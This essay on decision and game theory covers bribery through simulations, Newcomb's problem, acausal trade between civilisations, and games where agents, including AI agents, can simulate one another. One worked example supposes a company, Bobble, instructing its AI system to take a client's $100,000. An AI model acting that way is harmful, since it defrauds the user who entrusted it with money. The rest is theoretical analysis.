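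The briber needs to know which simulations cooperated, and it can observe this directly. It doesn't need to see what the original does, because the rewards don't depend on that, but it does need the original to behave as the simulations did. If the original does so with probability a, the briber expects to gain only 3a, so a must be above 2/3 even if the target trusts the briber completely. If the target doesn't, the product of a and d must be above 2/3.

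A briber that can observe the original might try to save money by running the simulations only if the original cooperates, so that it never rewards simulations of a target that defected. But a target that expects its other instances to defect would conclude that there are no simulations, so it must be the original and should defect. A target that expects them to cooperate would think it was probably a simulation and cooperate. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, as it is when all the simulations share a single prize.

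The arrangement works better with a world-directed target that values rewards in base reality whichever instance earns them. The original's cooperation would cause those rewards, so it would have reason to cooperate even if it knew it was the original. The briber could therefore offer it a contract instead of running simulations.

### Why bribers forbid testing

The target must have no evidence about whether it is the original or a simulation, because no reward can sway a target that knows it is the original.

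Suppose that before choosing, each instance has a probability t of learning whether it is real or simulated, and otherwise learns nothing. The briber rewards every simulation that cooperates. An instance that learns nothing has the same credence of being simulated as before, because the test fails equally often for the original and the simulations. The rewards together must therefore still exceed 2. Simulations that discover they are simulations happily cooperate and collect. But the original now cooperates only if it has learned nothing, so the briber's expected gain falls to 3(1 − t). The briber can profit only if

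3(1 − t) > 2

which means t must be below 1/3. If t is 0.2, the briber expects to gain 2.4 and can still afford the bribe. If t is 0.5, it expects to gain 1.5 and can't.

Flaws that appear only in the simulations lead to the same limit. Suppose each simulation notices a flaw with probability t. The original never learns for certain that it is real, but finding no flaws makes it more confident that it is, so it requires a larger reward. The rewards must total more than 2/(1 − t), which is below 3 only if t is below 1/3. A test that can tell an original that it is real, but never reveals a simulation, interferes less with the bribe. An instance that learns nothing from the test becomes more confident that it is a simulation and accepts a smaller reward, so the briber can still profit unless the test is certain to work.

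The briber can protect itself by refusing to reward simulations that know they are simulations. Their cooperation is of no use to the briber, because it isn't evidence of what an original would do without knowing whether it was simulated. With the two-sided test, the briber then expects to give out just over 2(1 − t) in rewards for a gain of 3(1 − t). Its net gain is just under 1 − t, which is positive unless the test always works.

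If nothing stopped it, a target would use any free test of whether it is the original or a simulation. A conclusive test saves the original the 2 it would have lost by cooperating and leaves a simulation's payoff unchanged. With nine simulations, an instance that doesn't know which it is has a one-in-ten chance of being the original, so the test is worth 0.2 to it. But if every instance tests, the original always defects and the briber has no reason to make the offer.

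Bribers therefore forbid testing, as Matolcsi does in his proposal, and give nothing to simulations that test. The target can then either skip the test and cooperate or run the test and give up any reward. It skips the test when n · r is greater than 2, which was already the condition for accepting the bribe, so the ban doesn't require a larger reward. The ban also doesn't need enforcement in base reality. The original could test itself without anyone seeing, but it can't know that it is the original until it has run the test, and it would lose the reward if it turned out to be a simulation.

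The ban can't stop the target from coming across evidence by accident. It also works only if the target trusts the briber to reward those that obey it.

Oesterheld gives a similar example of information harming the people who receive it. A postal worker who is very good at predicting the answers in a cooperation game tells each player how the others will respond. Suppose a player who had meant to cooperate hears that 18 of the other 19 will defect. That player no longer has reason to cooperate, because its own choice is now poor evidence about theirs. The others hear similar news and also defect. The news would have done no harm if the players had committed in advance to cooperating whatever the postal worker said.

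A target that heard about the bribe before the briber copied it might make a similar commitment. Suppose the target counts the simulations' rewards as its own, and the briber won't make the offer to anyone likely to find out whether they are the original or a simulation. The target would then gain on average by visibly committing to cooperate even if it learns that it is the original. CDT recommends this commitment because it causes the briber to make the offer. It can't have that effect once the briber has made its decision.

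### Davidson and his critics

In 2026, Tom Davidson's post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* led to an argument about whether simulation could support trade between whole civilisations. Davidson suggests that traders would want to simulate our period in particular, because it comes shortly before a civilisation can lock in deals. The simulation would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even people who simulated us for entertainment would have this information and could sell it to traders. One commenter found the last point weak because people produce useful information far more often than they sell it.

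Another critic thought the title too confident, arguing that nobody has a formal decision theory that implies acausal trade and is free of serious flaws. The critic added that whoever is simulating us might follow a theory that doesn't recommend such trade, or might not want anything we have. The critic acknowledged that Davidson is more careful elsewhere, and quoted Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), which says that acausal cooperation depends on the agents' decision theories and on how strongly they think their choices correlate with those of others.

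The reply, apparently Davidson's, was that one doesn't have to settle on a theory. Even CDT allows "sim-based trade", while EDT and updateless decision theory both seem to support acausal trade. Updateless decision theory follows the policy one would have chosen before learning one's situation. So it would be enough for some powerful agents to follow any of the three theories. The critic wasn't persuaded, partly because people are bad at surveying the possible answers to a philosophical question. The critic pointed out that nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating for the first half-century of decision theory.

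Davidson's claim about CDT holds for the targets. But somebody has to run the simulations and deliver the reward, and a causal decision theorist that knows it is in base reality and out of contact with the targets has no reason to do either. So the simulators would have to follow another theory, have committed themselves while they could still influence the targets, or suspect that they too are simulated and that somebody is watching whether they deliver the reward.

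The critic also raised the problem of free-riding. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can simulate only a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. A civilisation can then benefit from trade with others that never simulated it specifically, without contributing its own share. If enough civilisations do this, trade may break down.

Part of the reply was that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should also be simulated a million times. This is correct on average, so sampling needn't make the targets sceptical. With a million simulations of each civilisation and one original, a civilisation's credence that it is simulated is 0.999999, however many civilisations there are.

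But it doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride. Suppose one of a billion civilisations stops simulating. The average number of simulations of each civilisation falls from 1,000,000 to 999,999.999, and civilisations that aren't in contact couldn't detect the change. The one that stopped saves all the resources it would have used on simulations and rewards, and gives up no benefit that it could have caused by continuing.

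Davidson's other suggestion deals with this more directly. Each civilisation would reward the ones it simulates only if it saw them rewarding their own simulations, so giving rewards would be part of the behaviour being tested. If a civilisation spends c on running and rewarding simulations, and receives R for this if it is itself a simulation, then under CDT it should keep doing so as long as q · R is greater than c. When q is close to 1, R only needs to be slightly larger than c.

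The reply describes this as a stable equilibrium but concedes that it is unclear whether we could reach it. This is a serious difficulty for causal decision theorists, because if nobody runs simulations and everybody knows it, q is 0 and nobody has a reason to start. They would start if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that others were already running simulations. The scheme also takes a lot of resources, since a simulator has to keep each simulated civilisation running until it runs simulations of its own, and then either run those too or fake them convincingly.

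The reply adds that when the civilisations you simulate start running their own simulations, you can insert your universe into those simulations, which is supposed to guarantee trade in both directions. This would show you how a partner would treat you if its sample included you. But the partner's original draws its own sample in base reality, and inserting your universe into a simulation does not add you to that sample.

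Free-riding is also a problem for trade between parties who are in contact. Forethought illustrates this with a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy, which they can use either to simulate themselves or to create something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. If everyone switches to the shared good, each person gets a million times as much of it as one galaxy could provide, and is a thousand times better off. But each would do better still by continuing to simulate themselves while the others switch. Governments can solve this by taxing people. Forethought finds voluntary contracts surprisingly unpromising, partly because people might even alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good so that they can avoid contributing.

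Civilisations that can't reach each other have no government to tax them. According to Forethought, evidential decision theorists wouldn't need one, because an agent that keeps its resources for itself gets evidence that everyone who reasons similarly is doing the same. Such agents might spend resources on simulations that a causal decision theorist would not run. A causal decision theorist among them would cooperate in case they were simulating it, but would run no simulations of its own unless it thought they were checking for that too.

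## A predictor that simulates the chooser: Newcomb's problem

A briber runs simulations to get something from the target. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no such aim, but if it predicts by simulating the chooser, it gives a causal decision theorist much the same reason to choose differently.

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. You see a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would one-box, and otherwise left that box empty.

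The usual causal argument is for two-boxing. The million is either there or not, and nothing you do now can change that. Two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. You gain $1,000 either way, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 by defecting.

One-boxers nevertheless tend to leave with far more money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note that this has not settled the debate, because a defender of CDT can reply that two-boxers make the best of their situation. They also note that CDT itself recommends committing to one-boxing, and even paying to commit, if you can do so before the predictor observes you, but recommends two-boxing afterwards.

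### The chooser as the prediction

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005) that a chooser in this position may be the predictor's simulation. The statistician Radford Neal argued the same in a 2006 paper on anthropic reasoning.

The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting your choice, which you could base on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an odd number of letters. A predictor that reliably gets such choices right would need your memories and your way of using them, so it would in effect be running a copy of you. The copy would see two boxes and wonder what to do, just as you do, so you can't rule out that you are the copy. If you are, the predictor hasn't yet filled the box, and your choice will cause it to put the million in or leave it out.

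Neal also defended this view in the discussion of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, noting that people often have to act without knowing whether someone they could influence has already decided.

Cooper and colleagues work out what the possibility is worth. Suppose you think you are as likely to be the simulation as the real chooser, and in either case you want the real chooser to end up with more money. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you are real, so its advantage is

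0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

For any q, one-boxing is better whenever

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

or when q is above 1/1001, which is just under a tenth of one percent. The predictor is in effect making the offer to copy a simulation's move, but on far better terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same offer required a q above 0.4.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* extends the argument to counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks you for $100 after tails and pays you after heads if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Suppose Omega predicts by simulating you, and runs the simulation only after heads. Then exactly one instance of you faces the request whichever way the coin lands, so halfers and thirders agree that q is 1/2. With the $10,000 prize used earlier, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Being someone who would pay was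 worth the same amount before the toss, but here a causal decision theorist pays without a prior commitment.

### A less accurate predictor

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. Judged in advance, one-boxing is still much better, since it earns $750,000 on average, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing.

A predictor could achieve this accuracy by tossing a coin. After heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. After tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Its prediction is then right half the time after heads and always after tails. This is the same coin toss as before, so q is 1/4 for a halfer and 1/3 for a thirder, both far above 1/1001. The expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

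The choice of rule makes no practical difference with these prizes, but it would if the transparent box held $400,000. One-boxing would still have the higher expected payoff in advance, at $750,000 against $650,000. The thirder would take one box, since a third of $1,000,000 is more than two thirds of $400,000. The halfer would take both, since a quarter of $1,000,000 is less than three quarters of $400,000.

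### Why thirding admits the best policy

The causal thirder does well here because, as Piccione and Rubinstein showed, a causal thirder can always settle on the policy that is best in advance. A policy is called ratifiable, meaning that it passes the causal test, if the agent can't gain by departing from it at a single decision point.

If the whole policy changes very slightly, so that every instance has a tiny extra chance of choosing a certain act, the expected payoff changes by almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing each instance separately while the others stay as they were. Thirding weights each instance by how often it can be expected to occur, so the gain that a causal thirder calculates is this sum divided by the expected number of instances. In the 75% case, one-boxing is worth $499,000 more when evaluated in advance and there are 1.5 instances on average, so the thirder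 calculates a gain of $332,667.

For a thirder, the best policy always passes the test. If a thirder could gain by departing from it, a slight change to the policy would raise the expected payoff, so the policy wouldn't be the best. A halfer uses different weights, so the gain a halfer calculates from departing need not match the effect of any change in policy.

But the test only detects improvements from small changes. A policy also passes if every small change would lower the expected payoff but some large change would raise it. Even the worst policy can pass if the expected payoff has zero slope there.

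### What simulations can stand in for

Most predictors don't toss coins and run simulations, and similar people don't simulate each other at all. Cooper and colleagues ask when an agent can treat the situation as if they did. They use a "dependence function" F(p), which gives the probability that the other party cooperates if the agent would cooperate with probability p. For a perfect copy, F(p) = p. For the 75% predictor, where p is the probability of one-boxing and F(p) is the probability of a full box, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

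The other party's response may depend on how likely the agent is to choose each act. Simulations can reproduce this dependence exactly if the other party could respond the same way by running a fixed number of simulations and acting on the simulated choices, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible when the probability of each response is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. The terms correspond to possible patterns of simulated choices, and the coefficients come from the probability of the response after each pattern, which can't be negative.

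Some simple dependences fail this condition, such as F(p) = 4p(1 − p). The other party is then certain to cooperate with an agent that tosses a fair coin and to defect against one that always defects. However many times it simulates the coin-tosser, every simulation might defect. It would then have the same evidence as it gets from a constant defector, so it can't be sure of responding correctly to both.

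The main example in the paper does meet the condition. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, chooses twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea would cooperate with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

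Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. She would run six simulations over two occasions, so Dorothea, as a thirder, assigns probability 6/7 to being one of them. Three policies pass the causal test. The payoffs in the table follow from the formula.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff | Rank among all policies |
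|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | neither best nor worst |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | worst |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | best |

The worst policy is unstable. If Dorothea expects to cooperate slightly more often than it prescribes, she does better by cooperating, and if she expects to cooperate slightly less often, she does better by defecting. But once she expects always to defect, she has no reason to change. Modelling Theodora as a simulator allows a causal decision theorist to adopt the best policy but doesn't ensure that she will.

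In a second version, F(p) is √(0.8p + 0.1), and Dorothea does best by always cooperating. No fixed number of simulations reproduces this square root exactly, but a large number can come close. Theodora could run a thousand simulations and use the share that cooperate in place of p. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any continuous F, meaning one without sudden jumps, the best policies in the approximate problem approach the best policies in the real one as the number of simulations grows.

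If the dependence is also differentiable (it has a definite slope everywhere), the simulations only have to match the response to small changes in policy, because the causal test depends on nothing else. The last method in the paper uses no simulations and instead gives Dorothea some credence that she is Theodora, with a weight that depends on how strongly Theodora responds to her.

All of these methods fail when the dependence jumps. A variant of Newcomb's problem, made up here for illustration, shows why. The predictor has two assistants and leaves the opaque box empty only if both report a two-boxer. Each assistant reports a two-boxer if there is any chance that the agent will take both boxes. The best policy is to be certain to one-box, which earns $1,000,000. But suppose a causal decision theorist expects to follow this policy. If it is the real chooser, it gains $1,000 by taking both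 boxes. If it is the source of one assistant's report, it loses nothing by two-boxing, because the other assistant still reports a one-boxer and the million stays in the box. So it takes both boxes if it gives any credence to being real.

With a smooth response, the agent could take both boxes very occasionally at almost no risk, so certain one-boxing would not be the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable. Roughly, they count a rule as reasonable if it gives some credence to being each exact copy that may exist and none to being in situations that can't arise under the expected policy.

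### Is there anyone to be?

The original argument assumes that the predictor runs an instance of you, and that you could be that instance. The first commenter on Aaronson's post said that the solution depended on prediction requiring a complete emulation, and doubted that prediction requires one. The doubt is reasonable, because a predictor might look at your genes or at what people like you have done before, and neither method involves a copy of you deciding which boxes to take.

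With the usual prizes, however, a small chance of a simulation is enough to justify one-boxing. Let s be the probability that the predictor simulates you once, and suppose that otherwise it uses some method that your present choice can't affect. A thirder should one-box if s is above 1/1000, and a halfer if s is above 2/1001. Someone who is 99% sure that the predictor works from genes should still one-box. But these thresholds depend heavily on the prizes. If the transparent box held $900,000, the thirder would need s to be above 0.9 and the halfer would need it to be above about 0.95.

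A chooser that knows there is no simulation has no such reason to one-box. Cooper and colleagues suggest that it might identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that whether you count something as yourself should depend on how it behaves. That is a much stronger claim than Aaronson's and Neal's. A chooser can be unsure which of two instances it is if both see two boxes, but it can't be unsure whether it is a forecast written on paper, because the forecast doesn't see anything.

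Their more general methods also produce numbers that are hard to read as ordinary beliefs. In the square-root version, one method gives Dorothea a credence of 2/3 in being Theodora and another gives her 5/6. Both recommend cooperating, and Cooper and colleagues show that the choice between such methods doesn't affect which policies pass. But a belief about who one is should not be this easy to vary. The credences serve to justify a policy and are not evidence that anyone has simulated Dorothea.

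### Does the simulation care?

The sum of $499,500 also assumes that a simulated chooser wants the real one to have the money. Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* returns to Newcomb's problem. One reader asked what the simulated chooser would find when it opened the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation once it had its answer.

Neither possibility affects the argument for a chooser that cares about the real one, since the simulation has already made the choice that the prediction depends on. A selfish chooser takes both boxes, just as a selfish target refuses the offer to copy its move, because the million it could secure by one-boxing would go to somebody else. If q is 0.5, it expects to be $500 worse off by one-boxing. The predictor could persuade it to one-box by rewarding it inside the simulation, but the predictor would then be a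 briber.

The argument therefore applies to agents with world-directed goals and to people who care about their copies as they do about themselves, but not to everyone who faces Newcomb's problem.

### Whether this rescues CDT

Critics who think CDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem object to more than selfishness. They think it goes equally wrong in cases where uncertainty about one's identity doesn't help. CDT tells two selfish twins in a prisoner's dilemma to defect even if neither knows which twin they are. It also tells them to defect if they know who they are, because one has a blue hat and the other a red one, but their choices are still closely correlated. Anyone who thinks such twins should cooperate needs a reason that doesn't depend on simulations.

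Another objection is that the argument misidentifies why one-boxing is attractive. You could practise the problem with toy money, choosing on a whim, changing your mind at the last moment or spinning round with your eyes shut, and find every time that the opaque box is full if you one-box and empty if you don't. By the time the money was real, you would feel sure that one-boxing gets you a million, even if you had never wondered whether the predictor was simulating you.

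The practice rounds do, however, give a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box. A predictor that foresees arbitrary whims is much more likely to be running a detailed simulation than one that is merely good at guessing people's considered choices. The rounds that make one-boxing feel obvious therefore also raise q, which only has to reach 1/1001 for a causal decision theorist to one-box.

The objection about twins is harder to answer. Cooper and colleagues' broader methods can make cooperation ratifiable for twins with different coloured shoes, but only by letting a twin give credence to being in the other's position even though she can see her own shoes. A causal decision theorist's best reply is to accept that the simulation argument doesn't support cooperation between selfish twins, or between twins who know which one they are, and to defend defection in those cases on the usual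 grounds. The theorist can still maintain that CDT, combined with accurate beliefs, recommends one-boxing when there may be a simulation and the chooser cares about the real outcome. The critics are right that this falls short of a general defence of CDT, but a briber doesn't need one, because it decides how to predict the target and can make sure that there are simulations.

### An offer that CDT accepts at a loss

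In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist at worst gets less than it could have. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer on which it can expect to lose money, even though it is free to decline.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer has no way of randomising that she can't predict.

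The buyer reasons that the seller can't have expected it to take both boxes, so at least one of them holds $3. Whatever it thinks she predicted, it must therefore give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. That box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so CDT recommends buying it. But whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of being full, which makes its expected result

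0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The buyer can foresee this loss the day before. If the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20, a causal decision theorist that knows it will otherwise buy a box pays the fee. It then loses money for certain, although it could have lost nothing by declining both offers. The seller doesn't need to be a very accurate predictor either. If she is right 55% of the time, she still profits by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and about $2.22.

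Cooper and colleagues consider whether a buyer would do better if it might be the seller's simulation. In their version, the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, she puts $3 in one of them at random. The best policy for a buyer that can't randomise independently of its simulation is to buy nothing.

Suppose the buyer expects to follow that policy and buy neither box. If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the original won't buy anyway. If it is the original, each box has a 50% chance of holding $3, so buying one gains it $0.50 on average. It therefore buys one. Cooper and colleagues show that no other expectation about its own behaviour would lead it to decline either, as long as it thinks it might be the original. A simulated buyer that declines does nothing for an original that also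 declines, whereas a simulated one-boxer in Newcomb's problem causes the original to receive a million.

The original rules are slightly more favorable to the buyer, since a simulation that declines causes the seller to put $3 in both boxes. If the seller always simulates the buyer accurately, and the buyer has a q of 0.5 and expects to buy either box with equal probability, then declining is worth $1 to the buyer and buying only $0.50. But the buyer can't settle on declining, because once it expects to decline, it expects both boxes to contain $3 and wants to buy one.

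Independent randomisation solves the problem in Cooper and colleagues' version. If the original and the simulation can each toss their own coin, choosing a box at random earns $0.50 on average, and this is the only policy a causal thirder can settle on. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller can counter this by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a causal decision theorist that is sure it is real goes back to buying a box that the seller can predict.

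## Games in which players can simulate each other

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed procedure and has no stake in the outcome. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) give the predictor's role to a player with its own interests, who has to decide whether running a simulation is worth the payoff it gives up to do so.

### Paying to see the other player's move

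In their model, two players face an ordinary game, but one of them may first simulate the other, which lowers its own payoff by c. The simulation shows exactly what the other player will do, even if that player chooses at random. The simulator then makes the move that is best for itself. The simulated player either doesn't learn of the simulation or can't react to it.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, simulating the other player achieves nothing. The simulator does better by defecting whichever move it sees, so it has no reason to simulate, and the other player has no reason to cooperate. The briber that copies a simulation's move avoids this problem only if the target trusts it not to defect after the simulation. Simulation is more useful to a player who wants to cooperate with a cooperator but fears that the other player will defect.

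Kovařík and colleagues' main example is a trust game of this kind. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI system. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, they split a $50,000 profit equally. But Bobble could instruct the AI to take all $150,000, so Alice walks out and neither gains anything.

Now suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she could save the $7,000 by trusting Bobble without a simulation, which would tempt Bobble to steal. For them to do business in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone, both must be somewhat unpredictable.

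Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Compared with blind trust, simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 with probability d. She is indifferent between the two when

d × $100,000 = $7,000

or when d is 7%. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By defecting, it gets $150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates. It is therefore indifferent when she trusts it blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

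The same two conditions give the results at other prices.

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |

When the price of a simulation falls, Bobble defects less often and Alice gets the whole benefit. Alice simulates just as often as before, because her rate of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays the programmer. If the price is above $20,000, Alice does better by walking out.

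Even cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. When a simulation costs $7,000, there is another equilibrium in which Bobble defects at least 72% of the time. Simulating Bobble then gives Alice at most a 28% chance of finding a deal worth $25,000, so the simulation is worth no more than it costs, and she walks out as before.

Kovařík and colleagues extend the good result to what they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to a move before the other chose. As long as certain payoffs don't tie, simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both if it takes little enough from the simulator's payoff.

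### When simulation backfires

Simulation can also destroy cooperation that depends on privacy. In another of their examples, one player invites another to join a start-up that will earn them 100 each. The second player will keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could try to guess the password and steal the money, but it would go to jail if it guessed wrong, so without simulation it doesn't try and the business succeeds. If it can cheaply simulate the second player choosing a password, it will steal the money and end up with 200. The second player foresees this and declines the invitation, which leaves both worse off.

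The ability to simulate the other player can leave the simulator worse off, even when simulating is optional and carries no penalty. Suppose the simulator chooses Up or Down and the other player chooses Left or Right, with the simulator's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator's best reply is Down, so the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. Simulation in effect gives the other player the first move, so it can choose Right, knowing that the simulator's best reply is Up. The other player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1.

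In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. In some other games, both players do best when simulation has an intermediate price, because one player would refuse to play if it were free and the other would refuse if it were too expensive.

It is easy to work out in advance which kind of game one is in when simulating takes little from the simulator's payoff and no payoffs coincide. Each player then mixes at most two actions in any equilibrium, and the time needed to find all the equilibria grows linearly with the size of the payoff table. When payoffs can coincide, solving a game with simulation can be as hard as solving any two-player game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is also co-NP-hard to tell whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without simulation, so nobody expects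 to find a fast method that works for every game.

The results for the trust game depend on the simulator seeing the actual move. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study what happens if the simulator learns only the probability of each move. In their trust game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. Cooperation earns each of them $20,000, but the robot can instead steal $100,000 from Alice. Simulating the robot costs $2,000.

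Bob has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, because one that cooperates 83.5% of the time is just reliable enough for Alice to trust it once she has simulated it. But trusting this robot earns her only about $200 on average, which is less than the $2,000 that simulating it costs. She therefore doesn't simulate, and without simulation she walks out.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust Bob partially, without the robot noticing. Suppose partial trust exposes only $25,000 to theft and earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates. Bob now has to send a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, because Alice would respond to a less reliable one with partial trust, which earns him less. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob still occasionally sends a robot that always defects, but both players make a profit if simulation costs little enough, as it does at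 $2,000.

### A simulation that contains simulations

In the trust game, only one player can simulate the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let two AI agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they choose, and ask whether this could make the agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

A single simulation isn't enough. Agents that have watched a simulation know they are real, so neither can influence the other and both defect. The simulated agents' choices therefore make no difference. Kovarik and colleagues solve this by giving the simulated agents the same device:

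1. The two agents ask for a simulation. With probability 1 − p, say 1%, the device refuses and they have to choose immediately.
2. Otherwise, the device simulates the whole situation, including the agents' request for a simulation, which it again refuses with probability 1 − p.
3. Eventually it refuses. The agents at that deepest level have seen nothing, and they choose first.
4. The agents one level up see what those agents did and then choose. The agents above them see both pairs of choices, and so on up to the real agents, who choose last.
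5. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs.

An agent that has watched four levels knows that there are four below it, but not how many there are above it. The probability that there is at least one more above it is p, however many it has seen, so its credence q that it is being simulated is also p.

Thirders and most halfers agree on this, because in any one run at most one pair of agents chooses after seeing exactly four levels. The exception is a version of halfing that also counts the other points at which the agent chooses. This version gives odd answers even without simulations. If a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, a player in the first round who uses this version assigns only a 1/3 probability to a second round.

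Kovarik and colleagues assume that the simulated agents care only about what happens in base reality. This assumption is reasonable for an agent whose designer wants it to achieve something in the real world. An agent that cared only about the instance of itself making the choice would defect, just as a selfish target refuses the offer to copy its move.

Suppose that both agents cooperate if they have seen nothing but cooperation, and defect if they have seen a defection at any level below. Game theorists call this permanent punishment "grim trigger". An agent that has seen only cooperation gains 2 by defecting if it is real. If it is a simulation, its defection makes the agents at every level above defect too, and the real agent gets 2 instead of 3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

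p · 1 ≥ (1 − p) · 2

or when p is at least 2/3. At that value, the device runs two simulations per encounter on average. At 99% it runs ninety-nine.

The offer to copy a simulation's move required a q of only 0.4. Under that offer, a simulated defection lowers the original's payoff by 3 because the briber defects. Here, a simulated defection also makes the original defect, which raises its payoff by 2, so the net loss is only 1.

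The threshold of 2/3 also applies to grim trigger in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players meet again with probability p after every round. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games are equivalent: any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both, after rescaling. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and base reality to the last. Every round of the repeated game counts, though later rounds are less likely to take place, whereas with the device only the last round counts and any round may be the last. In both cases, the round that follows k others has a weight of pᵏ(1 − p).

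The device therefore also fails in the prisoner's dilemma if everyone knows the maximum number of levels. Suppose it never runs more than three simulations. An agent that has seen three knows it is real and defects. An agent that has seen two can infer that any agents above it will defect whatever it does, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, so even agents that have seen no simulations defect. The limit does no harm if the agents are uncertain enough about what it is. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each new level and may lose patience at any time.

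### A future move instead of a payment

When two agents can simulate each other, both are in the position of the bribe's target, though neither bribes the other. Each has reason to cooperate because it may be in a simulation run by the other agent, which will base its own move on what the simulated agent does. This reasoning is causal throughout, so it doesn't depend on whether one should take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

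This also avoids the problem that a briber has no reason to give the reward once the target has moved. The real agents don't know that they are real, so they have the same reason to cooperate as their simulations do. They don't have to commit to the punishment either, because an agent that expects the other to defect does best by defecting.

The rules of the game guarantee that someone runs the device. In practice, an operator who wanted to save computing power could refuse every request. The real agents would see no simulations and conclude that they were probably at the lowest level of a series of nested simulations. They would then cooperate anyway, until they found out that the operator never ran any simulations.

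Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which a trusted operator could run the simulations today. Alice and Bob would each give a large sum to a charity if the other did, but each fears that the other will give nothing. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each, and each gives her a program that reads the amounts from any lower-level simulations and returns an amount to donate. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and donates what the top-level programs return. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so they cannot determine which level they are on. If the programs instead had to log into their owners' bank accounts to send the money, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' websites. Cryptography might one day let the players run the simulation jointly, without Cecile.

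Even an honest operator can't ensure a fair outcome. Repeated games have many equilibria, and all of them are also equilibria with the device. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure at least 2 by defecting. If p is high enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs above 2 can occur in equilibrium. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent insists on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of levels below is divisible by ten. If the other agent refuses, the first defects from then on.

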